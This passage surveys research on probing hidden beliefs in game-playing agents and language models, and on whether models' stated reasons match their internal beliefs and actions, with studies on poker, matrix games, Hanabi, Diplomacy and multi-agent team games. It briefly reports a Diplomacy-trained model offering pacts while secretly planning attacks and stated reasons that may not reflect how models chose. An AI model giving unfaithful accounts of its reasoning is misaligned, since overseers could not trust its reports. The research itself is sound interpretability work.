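Liu, Lever and colleagues added the baseline trained on raw observations in a similar study, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021). They trained two-a-side teams whose players controlled simulated human bodies, and defined 44 binary features of the game. For each feature, they trained a linear probe on the last five observations, and both a linear and a nonlinear probe on the agent's memory. The table gives some of the results as balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "yes" cases and "no" cases, so guessing scores 50%.

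| Feature | Observations, linear probe | Memory, linear probe | Memory, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is on the ground | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Agent is closest to the ball | 65% | 88% | 88% |
| Opponent is closest to the ball | 62% | 80% | 79% |
| Ball is in the opponents' half | 63% | 80% | 83% |
| Teammate is on the ground | 87% | 79% | 81% |
| Opponent is on the ground | 85% | 68% | 69% |

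Telling who is closest to the ball requires comparing distances, which a linear probe can't do directly from positions. The rise from 65% to 88% therefore suggests that the network had done at least part of the comparison. In the last two rows, by contrast, a visible fact becomes harder to read from the memory. Liu and colleagues suggest that a fallen teammate may matter less to the agent's behaviour.

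Hardly any of this was hidden from the agents. They received enough information to locate the ball, the goals and the edges of the pitch exactly, as well as the positions of the other players' hands, feet and pelvis. A nonlinear probe on the raw observations might also have identified the closest player, but Liu and colleagues did not include one. Their results show that the network made some visible facts easier to decode, but not that it inferred hidden ones.

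Liu and colleagues also tested what information the policy uses by changing its input instead of its activations. They moved one object at the start of a game and measured how much the policy's action probabilities changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate. Late in training, it had less than five times as much. The policy evidently came to depend more on the teammate's position, although this test does not show how the network represented it.

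### Why the target should be a belief

An opponent's card is a different kind of target, because the activations depend only on the agent's record, which may not determine the card. The best accuracy that any probe can reach on average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_c P(c \mid s_i)\right],$$

where $c$ is the hidden card and $s_i$ the agent's record.

When an agent holds the Queen in Kuhn poker, this limit rises from 50% to 75% after an equilibrium opponent bets. But a probe can reach 75% by always predicting "King", even if the network contains no estimate of the odds.

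The right target is therefore the correct belief, which a researcher can calculate with Bayes' rule. A probe can in principle match this target exactly, so any remaining error is informative. If the calculation is too hard, the researcher can instead use the true cards as training labels and have the probe output probabilities. With enough data, these should approach the best estimate that this kind of probe can extract from the activations.

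The calculation should use the policies of the opponents the network trained against. If those opponents bluffed more often than an equilibrium policy does, a researcher who used the equilibrium odds as the target would count a correct belief as an error.

Very small games make the test too easy to pass. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets, and against a fixed opponent, the belief about the opponent's card in each one never changes. A table of six betting probabilities contains no estimate of that card, yet a probe that could tell which entry was in use could learn the belief that goes with it. A convincing test needs a game with many more possible records of what a player has seen, some of them held out of the probe's training, and a comparison with a probe trained on the records themselves.

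### Why a sequence predictor would carry a belief

There is a theoretical reason to expect beliefs inside a network trained to predict what comes next in a sequence. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, worked with hidden Markov models, processes that move between hidden states and emit a token, such as a 0 or a 1, at every step. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a process in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. An observer whose belief is the row of probabilities $\eta$ should update it after seeing $x$ to

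$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The numerator weights each new state by how well it explains the token, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, applied once per token.

One of their examples repeats a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random bit. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After 1 and then 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both beliefs give even odds on the next token but different predictions one step later. If the next token is 0, the token after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

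A predictor that merged these two beliefs would make avoidable mistakes. A recurrent network has to keep them apart, because its memory is all it retains of the past. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, can look back at earlier tokens and work out the difference later, so the argument is weaker for transformers. That makes it worth testing on them.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on such sequences and fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct belief. For Mess3, a three-state process, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the map recovered this pattern closely from 64 activations. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point moved to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern could not have come from the fitting method alone.

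Another process, Random-Random-XOR, has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The transformer's layers taken together preserved all the differences between these beliefs, but the last layer did not, so a probe of that layer alone would have missed some of them. Distances between the beliefs in the activations matched distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The transformer had therefore kept information it did not need to predict the next token.

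The shuffled beliefs and the comparison with next-token predictions make the result strong evidence that the beliefs were decodable. To test whether the transformer used them, a researcher would still have to alter the activations.

### The poker transformer

*Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, December 2025) looked for beliefs in a transformer trained on poker. The network was the size of the smallest GPT-2 language model, with about 87 million parameters. It learned to fill in missing parts of text records of more than two million synthetic hands of six-player Texas hold'em. The simulated players chose their actions from an estimate of their winning chances and a randomly assigned style, which included how often they bluffed. The transformer did not learn to win, so it is a model of other players' games and not a poker agent.

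The first set of probes predicted hand rank, the category of a player's best hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. Linear probes were right about 80% of the time and nonlinear probes about 98%. The data had too few straights and flushes to test those hands. A second probe, also nonlinear, predicted the player's chance of winning, as estimated by simulation. Kamel and colleagues hid the other players' cards for this test, and the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimates. A straight-line fit would therefore account for roughly a third of the variation (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

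Hand rank can be worked out from the player's own cards and the shared cards, both of which appear in the text, so it is not hidden information. The probes worked best in the early layers, where a nonlinear probe could calculate much of the answer from the cards. Kamel and colleagues do not report the same probes on the raw cards or on an untrained network, so it is hard to say how much the transformer had computed.

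The chance of winning is closer to a belief, since it depends on what the opponents might hold. However, a network could learn that a pair of Aces has a good chance against almost any hand without using the bets as evidence. A useful baseline would be the chance of winning calculated from only the player's own cards and the shared cards. If the simulation that produced the labels also ignored the bets, even a perfect probe would not show that the network infers anything from the opponents' behaviour.

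Different beliefs can also give the same winning chance, so the chance doesn't determine the belief. A player may have an even chance because the opponent almost certainly has a similar hand, or because the opponent is equally likely to have a much better or a much worse one. Before any shared cards appear, a full belief would give a probability to each of the 1,225 two-card hands that don't include the player's own cards. Kamel and colleagues wrote the simulated players, so they could estimate these probabilities with Bayes' rule and use them as a target.

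The appendix to the paper argues that the transformer ought to contain such a belief. Part of the argument is a proof that the probability of any future event $F$ is a weighted sum over the belief:

$$P(F \mid s) = \sum_h b(h)\, v_F(h),$$

where $s$ is the record so far and $v_F(h)$ is the probability of $F$ if the hidden state is $h$. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player with the Queen wins a showdown with probability $b(\text{Jack}) \cdot 1 + b(\text{King}) \cdot 0$.

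This shows how to get from a belief to a prediction, but not that a network stores the belief in a form a linear probe can read. The appendix assumes that it does, and also claims that a next-token predictor must carry at least as much information as the full belief. That claim is too strong for a single prediction, because two different beliefs can lead to the same prediction, and the last layer in the Random-Random-XOR experiment had lost some of the differences between beliefs.

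The appendix describes experiments that would test the idea properly, using linear probes for the odds of different hands and "causal edits along probe directions". The paper reports no results for either, and its conclusion leaves extracting the transformer's beliefs to future work. The paper therefore gives evidence that hand rank and, to some extent, winning chances can be decoded. It does not yet show that the transformer represents a distribution over the opponents' cards, or that changing such a distribution would change the transformer's predictions.

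### When reward does not teach the state

There is less reason to expect beliefs about hidden information in a policy trained for reward than in a network trained to predict. The table of six probabilities is enough for perfect play in Kuhn poker, and none of them is an estimate of the opponent's card. A larger policy network may also learn good responses to common situations without representing what is hidden.

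Allchin studied this with finite automata, simple machines that change state with every symbol they receive. In the parity task, the symbols are 0s and 1s. The agent chooses about half of them and the rest are random. It sees every symbol and earns a reward only if the final number of 1s is even. The agent is never shown the current state, odd or even, but could always work it out by counting. The task tests whether an agent learns to compute and remember a useful fact. Allchin points out that this is not belief tracking, because nothing remains uncertain.

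The network often did not represent the hidden state. With a weak learning algorithm, agents earned 66% of the best possible reward on parity, about the same as random play, and the probe did no better than chance. The same kind of network tracked the state perfectly when Allchin trained it on the correct answers, so its size was not the problem. A stronger algorithm did better on parity but still failed on many other tasks. It had particular trouble with automata in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same one, so the agent has to remember everything. Average probe recovery was below one half on 86 of 103 new automata of this type.

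Most agents that failed to encode the state also earned little reward. Of the 153 new automata in the experiment, 106 fell below the recovery threshold, and agents earned at least 85% of the best reward on only two of those. An agent could also encode the state and still earn little. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common state, but the agent earned only 41% of the best reward.

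Allchin then changed the activations to correspond to a different state and counted how often the agent switched to the action that state called for. Seven agents that had received extra training to predict the true state switched in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% after a random change of the same size. Five other agents had learned only from reward, in a task where the sequence had to end in 101. They switched in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% after random changes, and in two of the five the targeted change worked no better than a random one.

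Those five agents differed only in their random training seed. Even when the state is decodable, a researcher can't assume that an agent uses it just because another agent trained the same way did.

### Reading a partner's intent

An agent must infer its partner's goal from the partner's behaviour, which it does not have to do for a count of 1s. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, an informal 2026 blog post, describes a small experiment on this, adapted from a study of planning in the puzzle game Sokoban. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and have to reach separate goals through three corridors. Each sees its own goal but not its partner's, and they lose reward if they collide in a corridor.

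The author trained linear probes on one agent's memory to predict which corridor its partner would take. At the start of an episode, the F1 score averaged over the three corridors was 0.344, about the level of chance. By the fifth step it had reached 0.903. The low initial score suggests that the partner's goal had not leaked into the agent's input. But the agent could see its partner moving, and by then the partner's position may have made the corridor obvious. The post gives no score for a probe trained on that position alone, so the result shows that the corridor could be decoded from the agent's memory, but not how much the agent had inferred.

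The author next tried to insert a false belief by adding the probe's direction for one corridor to the agent's memory during play. The action probabilities changed slightly at that step, but the agent's longer-run behaviour did not. Only the change for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random change, 1.35 times as large. The author thinks the policy probably reads the partner's intent from a different combination of activations. The agent may also have corrected the false belief when it next saw its partner, or it may never have used this information.

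Attempts to move to harder games ran into other problems. In Sokoban levels designed for one player, one agent solved the puzzle while the other stood still, so there was no cooperation to study. The author then tried existing agents for Overcooked, a game in which partners prepare and deliver soup. Their networks compressed the whole kitchen into 64 numbers before the memory, so the author could not link activations to particular places on the map. Adding the probe's direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points. The drop shows that the change affected play, but not which dish it affected, who was supposed to be holding it, or whether it had simply disrupted the network.

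In the corridor experiment, both agents also used the same network weights. The author warns that the decoded intent may be a product of this sharing rather than a real inference about another agent. Shared weights can't reveal the partner's private goal, but they make the partner act as the agent itself would in the same position. The author plans to train the next agents with separate weights.

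## Whether stated reasons match internal beliefs and actions

Researchers can study a network like AlphaStar only through its moves and its activations. If the player is a language model, they can also ask it which card its opponent probably holds and why it bet. Its answers are much easier to read than activations, but they may not describe what produced the action.

### Accurate, faithful and plausible answers

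An answer about the game is accurate if it matches the facts, or the correct odds when the player's record doesn't determine the facts. A reason for an action is faithful if it names something that influenced the choice, and plausible if it sounds convincing to the listener.

Suppose a model must choose between actions A and B against an opponent who usually plays B. It picks A and explains, "My opponent usually plays B, and A scores higher against B." The statement about the opponent is accurate and the reason is plausible. A researcher then swaps the names of the model's two actions, so that the better one is now called B. If the model still picks A, it chose by name and its stated reason was not faithful. The faithful reason would have been "I chose it because it was named A", which few listeners would find plausible.

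### Stated beliefs and decoded beliefs

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared what language models say about hidden facts with what a probe can read from their activations. They used three models with public weights, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B for up to 30 rounds. The model sees the payoffs and all past choices, but has to infer how often the opponent plays each action.
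- Generalized Kuhn poker has three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. A language model plays every seat.
- The Chameleon is a party game, here with four players. Everyone sees a list of 16 words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which word is the secret one. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping the vote or, if caught, by guessing the word.

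The researchers trained linear probes to predict five hidden facts from the model's activations just before it chose its action. They also gave the model the same description of the game and asked it about each fact directly. The facts were the opponent's strategy in a matrix game, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card, the secret word and the identity of the chameleon. The probes were more accurate than the stated answers in four of the five comparisons. In some cases, the stated answers were only slightly better than always giving the most common answer.

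The exception was the secret word. The researchers did not train a probe for it because, they explain, the words have no order, unlike card numbers, and predicting them directly would have required a much more complex probe. Instead, they measured how closely the activations aligned with the model's own internal vector for each candidate word. The stated answers beat this cruder method, but that is little evidence of how well a trained probe would have done.

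The probes were trained on hundreds or thousands of games labeled with the correct answers, while the models had no comparable training in answering the questions. If a model consistently overestimated how often its opponent played A, a probe could learn to correct the error. Part of the gap between the probes' estimates and the models' answers may therefore come from the probes' training rather than from a better estimate that the model held but didn't report.

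To check that the probes weren't computing the answers themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw payoffs and past actions from Llama's matrix games. It estimated the opponent's strategy, which is mostly counting, almost as well as the probe did. But it performed at chance level at finding the equilibrium, which no weighted sum of the payoffs can do. The probe stayed well above chance, so Llama had evidently done part of that calculation. This check covered only the matrix games, so it doesn't show how much the models had inferred about an opponent's card in poker.

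The model's stated answers were related to its activations. In the matrix games, probes could predict what the model would say about its opponent more easily than they could predict the truth about the opponent.

### How beliefs respond to new evidence

A player with a good first estimate still has to revise it correctly. In one version of the matrix game, the prompt tells the model that the opponent is one of two types. In one example, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds of the second type should be multiplied by $0.63/0.28 = 2.25$, regardless of the round.

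On a logarithmic scale, the correct change in the odds between types $z$ and $z'$ after action $a_t$, and the change in the model's actual belief $\hat b$, are

$$\Lambda_t = \log \frac{\pi_z(a_t)}{\pi_{z'}(a_t)}, \qquad \hat\Delta_t = \log \frac{\hat b_t(z)}{\hat b_t(z')} - \log \frac{\hat b_{t-1}(z)}{\hat b_{t-1}(z')}.$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, across many games, between how much a model's belief changes and how much it should change given the evidence. Because it measures only changes, a model with a bad starting estimate can still score well. A belief that always moved half as far as it should would also have a perfect correlation, so the researchers also fitted a line to the changes, whose slope should be 1.

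The poker analysis required knowing how likely each opponent was to act as it did with each possible card. These probabilities came from the opposing language model itself, with each possible card substituted into its prompt.

At first, the decoded beliefs changed much more coherently than the stated ones. But the coherence of the decoded beliefs fell below half of its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. In Llama's matrix games, the slope began near 1 and then fell, so the decoded belief still moved in the right direction, but by too little. Stated beliefs also became less coherent over time.

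A related experiment tested which of the opponent's past actions were easiest to read from Llama's activations in round 15. A probe learned to identify the first and most recent actions after about 20 passes through its training data, but took longer to learn those from the middle rounds. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the beginning and end and defecting in between.

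### From belief to action

For the matrix games, the researchers could calculate how much a model would earn if it acted optimally on its decoded belief. The best action is the one with the highest expected payoff,

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{a'} \hat b(a')\, u(a, a'),$$

where $\hat b(a')$ is the decoded probability that the opponent plays $a'$ and $u$ is the model's payoff. Choosing this action would have increased the model's expected payoff in about 95% of games. Acting optimally on the stated beliefs would also have improved the models' play.

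The 95% figure is the share of games that would improve, regardless of how much. A model that already gives the best action a probability of 0.99 still counts as gaining when that rises to 1. Average payoffs show more clearly that the loss was large. On a scale where random choice is 0% and perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy is 100%, Llama's own play reached 34.4%. Acting optimally on its decoded beliefs would have raised this to about 97.5%.

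Not all of this loss comes from ignoring beliefs. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and in about half of such games one action earns more whatever the opponent does. Their sample prompt describes a game of this kind. If the opponent plays A, the model earns 4.2 by playing A and 9.6 by playing B. If the opponent plays B, the model earns 4.4 by playing A and 7.9 by playing B. Choosing B requires no belief about the opponent, so a model that picks A has failed to compare the payoffs.

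The names of the actions caused some of Llama's errors. When the best response to the decoded belief was A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when the best response was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. Llama still favored A when B was listed first. An explanation that mentioned only the opponent and the payoffs would leave out this influence. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias.

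Across the three kinds of game, stating the belief in the prompt changed the models' action probabilities considerably, but their payoffs were sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

The researchers also added the probe's direction for a particular belief, such as "the opponent has a high card", to the model's activations, and compared the resulting action probabilities with those in a game where the belief was true. In the matrix games, the intervention moved the probabilities closer to this target in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50%. The effect was also at chance level in The Chameleon, which the researchers think was probably because they used the same crude word vectors as before. The decoded beliefs therefore had a weak influence on the models' choices in the matrix games.

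### Whether the decoded estimate is a belief

Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the estimate of a decision-relevant hidden variable that a linear probe can read from the activations leading to the action. The definition doesn't require the model to use this estimate, and they say they don't mean belief in the cognitive science sense. They chose accuracy as their main criterion because a game has a true hidden state to check against.

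The probe may find information that the model barely uses in its decision. The model might act on a richer representation spread over many activations, of which the probe captures only one component. Changing that component would then have little effect, even if the model did act on its real belief.

The researchers reply that the model would still be failing to use available information. Most parts of a transformer begin by applying a linear map to the activations, so the model's next calculation can use anything a linear probe can read. If the model acts on a less accurate estimate, it has failed to turn the available one into a good action, which is what they mean by a gap between belief and action. They add that the payoff comparison involves no intervention and doesn't depend on how the model represents its belief, and that the same gap appears with stated beliefs.

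The reply supports the claim that the models could have played better with the information they had. It doesn't show that a model believed one thing and acted against it, because the definition counts an unused estimate as a belief. The trained network also may not contain the linear map that extracts the estimate. The researchers found the probe's direction using the correct answers, which the model never received.

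In another experiment, the prompt described the two possible opponents only by their payoffs, so identifying the opponent's type meant working out how each would play at equilibrium. The probes for type were least accurate in this condition, in some cases hardly better than guessing. Yet Llama chose the best response to the true type in 94% of games and Qwen in 86%. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have gone straight from the opponent's past actions and the payoffs to a choice, without representing the type at all. If so, the explanation "I thought it was the second type" would name the correct type in many games without being a faithful account of how the model chose.

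### Results for stronger models

The appendix reports some of the same tests on GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Outside researchers can't inspect these models' activations, so the results concern only stated beliefs. GPT-5 and Claude wrote out their reasoning before answering, and in almost every test this made their stated beliefs much more accurate. Their beliefs still became less coherent over a long game, but more slowly.

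GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning, also preferred one action letter, B. The two reasoning models showed little of this bias. The researchers read some of Claude's reasoning and found that Claude stated beliefs about the opponent's strategy before choosing an action. This is consistent with the effect of writing the belief into the prompt.

GPT-5.4 mini's actions mostly matched its stated beliefs in the simplest games. Acting optimally on those beliefs would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of matrix games with two actions, but in 28.1% of those with three. The appendix gives this comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, so it doesn't show whether written reasoning makes actions match beliefs in larger games.

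### Turning solver output into reasons

In a matrix game against a fixed opponent, a good reason can identify the best action. In equilibrium poker, a reason often has to explain a mixture of actions, and language models have few good examples of this to learn from. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* argues that public poker discussion is a poor source because forum posts and coaching examples usually explain memorable hands or ways to exploit weak players. They seldom cover how often to take each action with every hand in the same position.

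In a pilot study, the researchers trained an open Qwen model on posts from Two Plus Two, a large poker forum. The model learned to use terms such as "range" and "blocker", and its explanations became more fluent and plausible. But it often explained a mixed decision, which calls for randomizing between actions, with a story about one hand. Its play did not improve as much as its explanations, and its choices did not reliably approach those of a solver, a program that computes approximate equilibrium policies.

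The researchers therefore built explanations from the output of a commercial solver for Texas hold'em:

1. They collected the solver's action probabilities and values for more than 250 million decisions.
2. They trained a decision tree to reproduce the probabilities. At each branching point, the tree divides the probability between branches using at most five numbers that summarize the situation, such as the strength of a possible draw. Each endpoint names a single action, so if 60% of the probability reaches endpoints marked "bet", the tree predicts a bet 60% of the time.
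3. For the hand they wanted to explain, they found others with the same shared cards and betting history that took a different route through the tree and for which the solver played differently.
4. They turned the difference between the hands, at the point where the routes separated, into a written rule.

In one example, the shared cards are 8, 6 and 5, and a player holding a 10 and a 9 has bet and now faces a raise. The solver calls 63% of the time, raises 37% and never folds. Without help, GPT-5.5 described the hand as a weak draw and gave folding a probability of 88%. The rule described how the hand differs in draw strength and expected value from a Jack and a 4, which the solver always folds, and from other hands that continue. With this rule, GPT-5.5 predicted 59% calls, 41% raises and no folds.

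The tree branches only on the displayed numbers, so a reason based on them is faithful to the tree. It is less clearly faithful to the solver, which calculated its policy differently. Limiting the tree to five numbers also made it less accurate. In two complete endgames, a best-responding opponent could gain about 0.35% of the starting pot against the limited tree, compared with about 0.14% against a tree that could use all the numbers. Some of those numbers, including the hand's expected value, come from the solver, so a player without one would not have them. A reason that cites a hand's expected value also does not explain why the hand has that value.

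To evaluate the rules, the researchers asked eight language model configurations to predict the solver's action probabilities for unseen hands. The solver's policy for each test hand differed by at least a set amount from its policy for every example in the rule, so the models could not succeed by copying an example. The table shows the average absolute error per action.

| Information given to the language model | Average error |
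|---|---|
| Situation and hand only | 0.211 |
| With the numerical summaries added | 0.256 |
| With the hand's route through the tree | 0.173 |
| With the route and the contrast with other hands | 0.100 |

Raw numbers made the predictions worse, and comparing hands helped more than showing the route alone. The full rule raised the share of cases in which the model identified the solver's most frequent action from 57.2% to 76.1%. Even in 230 cases where the models identified that action whether they had no help, the route alone or the full rule, the full rule reduced the error by 38.8% compared with the route alone.

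Three of the eight configurations gave 15, 29 and 68 usable answers with the full rule, while the others gave 99 or 100. The full rule kept its advantage over the route alone when the researchers compared the two on the same hands. The advantage was much smaller in a small version of Liar's Dice, with errors of 0.105 and 0.116. All the readers were language models, so the results don't show whether a poker player would understand the rules or play better because of them.

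### Explaining a hint to a partner

A partner in Hanabi also needs to know why a player gave a hint, but usually has to infer the reason from the hint alone. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this in five-player games. Whenever a model gave a hint, it wrote its reason and predicted how the receiver would interpret the hint. The receiver separately wrote what it thought the hint meant. Another language model scored how well the receiver's interpretation matched the stated reason, and how well the hinter had predicted that interpretation.

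All 14 models were better at interpreting hints than at predicting how a partner would interpret them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 87 out of 100 on interpretation and 68 on prediction. Success in the game correlated more strongly with interpretation scores (0.76) than with prediction scores (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding a partner's reason for a hint matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will understand one. The correlations can't establish this, because a generally stronger model may do better at everything.

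DeepSeek-R1 also had the highest average game score, 30 on a 100-point scale. If this is a percentage of the maximum, it equals 7.5 of Hanabi's 25 points, far below the 24.89 that the rule-based program WTFWThat averages with five players. Evidently, a receiver could describe a hint's purpose quite well while the team played badly.

The benchmark treats the hinter's stated reason as the true one, so a high score shows that two written statements agree, not that either is faithful. Suppose a model says it hinted "red" because its partner's red 1 was playable. A researcher could replace that card with a red 5 and see whether the model still gives the same hint. If it does, the stated reason would be doubtful, even if the partner guessed it correctly.

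### Finding explanations in a training run

Models can also produce far more text than anyone can read. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to explain how a model's behaviour changed as it learned Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory, negotiate in private messages and often betray each other. They trained the language model Qwen3-235B in two runs and recorded 6,400 games, but based most of their analysis on 900 games from the run in which its play improved.

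In one method, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They applied it to a different language model as that model read the Diplomacy agent's writing, so the features describe the writing rather than the agent's internal activity. The researchers looked for features that became more or less common during training, used a language model to describe them, and grouped similar ones into broader hypotheses. In another method, language models summarized the games in stages and proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

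The grouped features included stopping to correct a mistake, asking other players for information, proposing to divide the map, switching languages mid-conversation, and imitating Napoleon with royal titles. The summaries also described longer-term strategies, such as offering a pact to a player while secretly planning to attack. These strategies were visible because the records included the agent's private reasoning and diary as well as its messages. Comparing the private notes with the messages can expose a broken promise, but the agent wrote the notes too, and the reasons they give for its moves may not be its real reasons.

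Yan and colleagues first asked three experts whether each of 54 hypotheses was clear enough to apply and worth exploring. The experts rated hypotheses from grouped features well above those from single features, and also rated hypotheses from summaries highly.

The researchers then tested whether the hypotheses contained useful information. They showed three language models two short passages, one from early and one from late in training, and asked which came first. A hypothesis passed if it made the answers significantly more accurate. Of the grouped features, 26 of 29 passed, compared with 9 of 20 single features and 3 of 14 hypotheses from summaries.

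The test favoured some hypotheses over others. In the main version, the researchers chose one passage from text where the behaviour appeared, so the hypothesis was more relevant to it than to a random passage. Each passage was also only 250 tokens long, perhaps a few paragraphs, which is enough to show an agent talking like Napoleon but often too little to show it making a promise and later breaking it.

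In a further study, people tried to use the hypotheses in a task. Some feature-based hypotheses helped, but Yan and colleagues report that even features people found interesting could be "worse than useless" to them, and that people could not use most of the hypotheses written by language models. Experts' high ratings had therefore poorly predicted whether an explanation would help anyone.

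## Explaining a team's joint policy

In a team game, one member's action may make sense only alongside what its teammates are doing. A researcher then has to explain the joint policy, which is the collection of all the members' policies, $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$. In decentralized execution, each member acts on its own observations, without a shared view of the game. The probability of a joint action is therefore a product:

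$$\pi(a_1, \dots, a_N \mid s_1, \dots, s_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Decentralized execution limits how a team can work together. Suppose two agents that can't see each other must each choose one of two doors, and they earn a reward only if both choose the same door. If they choose independently at random, they match half the time. A central controller could pick a door at random and send both agents to it. Decentralized agents can match every time only if training has settled both on the same door. As with a Hanabi convention, nothing either agent observes during play would explain why they choose that door rather than the other.

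### Actions that look pointless alone

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) uses a test game called Pressure Plate, in which agents open doors to let others through. In a simple two-agent version, a holder stands on a plate to keep a door open while a walker goes through to collect a treasure worth 10 to the team.

| | Walker goes to the door | Walker stays where it is |
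|---|---|---|
| Holder stands on the plate | 10 | 0 |
| Holder stays away | 0 | 0 |

An observer who watched only the holder would see it standing still and collecting nothing, and one who watched only the walker might see it set off towards a closed door. Each action is worth 10 if the other agent does its part and nothing otherwise.

"Coordination" can mean that team members' actions fit together or that one member adjusts its actions to what another is doing. Agents can show the first without the second. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained three pursuers to catch an evader in a world whose edges wrap around. In one version, each pursuer saw only its own position and the evader's. These pursuers still learned fixed roles, each catching the evader from the same relative angle every time. They failed once their speed fell to 0.8 of the evader's, whereas pursuers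 that could see each other still caught it at half its speed.

Agents with no learned roles can also look coordinated. Grupen tested pursuers that ran straight at the evader and ignored each other. At 0.4 times the evader's speed, they were too slow to catch it, yet in one game they formed a triangle around it for 60 time steps. A common measure of coordination, the mutual information between one agent's action and a teammate's next action, rose slightly as these pursuers became slower. Grupen calls this "phantom coordination". All three pursuers respond to the same evader, so their actions can be statistically related even though they ignore each other.

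The trained pursuers that could see each other scored up to 0.375 bits per step on this measure, and the other strategies scored at most 0.15. This is better evidence of adjustment, but a researcher could test it more directly. They could change a teammate's position in one pursuer's input, keep the evader's position the same, and check whether that pursuer's action changes.

### Summarizing who did what, and in what order

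Boggess and colleagues explain a team's behaviour by the order in which it completes its tasks. Each agent's record gives the order of its own tasks, but there is no shared clock to show how one agent's tasks line up with another's. The method combines the records into a diagram:

1. List the tasks that each agent completed, in order.
2. Create one box for each task and label it with every agent that took part.
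3. Draw an arrow from each task to the next one that the same agent completed.
4. Delete any arrow whose order already follows from a longer path.

Suppose robot 1 clears an obstacle and then rescues a victim with robot 2, and robot 3 fights a fire. The diagram has arrows from the start to the obstacle, from the obstacle to the victim, and from the start to the fire. The victim's box is labeled with robots 1 and 2. Because the rescue was robot 2's first task, step 3 also draws an arrow from the start to the victim, which step 4 deletes. No path connects the fire to the other two tasks, so robot 3 may have fought it before, between or after them.

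A user can then ask when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, or what they do next. To answer "When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim?", the method collects diagrams from many simulated episodes and finds a minimal logical rule that separates the boxes where this happens from the other boxes. In the example, it would answer that the obstacle must be removed first and the fire *may* need to be fought. The method uses "may" for any condition whose order relative to the rescue is unknown.

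The words "must" and "may" are easy to misread. "Must" describes what distinguished the recorded rescues. Robot 1's policy might clear the obstacle first even if the rescue doesn't depend on it, so a researcher would have to block that task and rerun the policies to find out. "May" reflects missing information about timing. A full replay would show exactly when robot 3 fought the fire, but not whether the rescue depended on it.

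Boggess and colleagues prove that a diagram never contradicts any agent's own order and that each agent's full sequence appears along some path. They tested the method on four grid games: Pressure Plate, search and rescue, a foraging game in which agents collect food, and a warehouse game in which robots pick up and deliver items. Agents saw four squares in each direction in Pressure Plate and one in the others. The table covers the largest version of each game, and its last two columns give the number of conditions in the method's answers to "when" questions.

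| Game | Agents | Tasks | Boxes per diagram | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 0 | 153 |
| Pressure Plate | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 3 |

A baseline that drew a separate graph for each agent needed between 265 and 1,274 boxes, but its graphs covered 100 episodes, while each diagram covers only one. Boggess and colleagues suggest forecasting future behaviour with a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. In search and rescue, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so none was the most frequent. In the warehouse, the robots worked so independently that every condition became a "may", which left a list of 153 possible conditions that explains very little.

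In the first of two user studies, 20 people answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another. They got 4.25 out of 6 right on average with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. They rated the new summaries higher for completeness but not significantly higher on the other six measures, including understanding and trust. Participants saw each diagram as a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules, so the study didn't test whether people can read the diagrams themselves.

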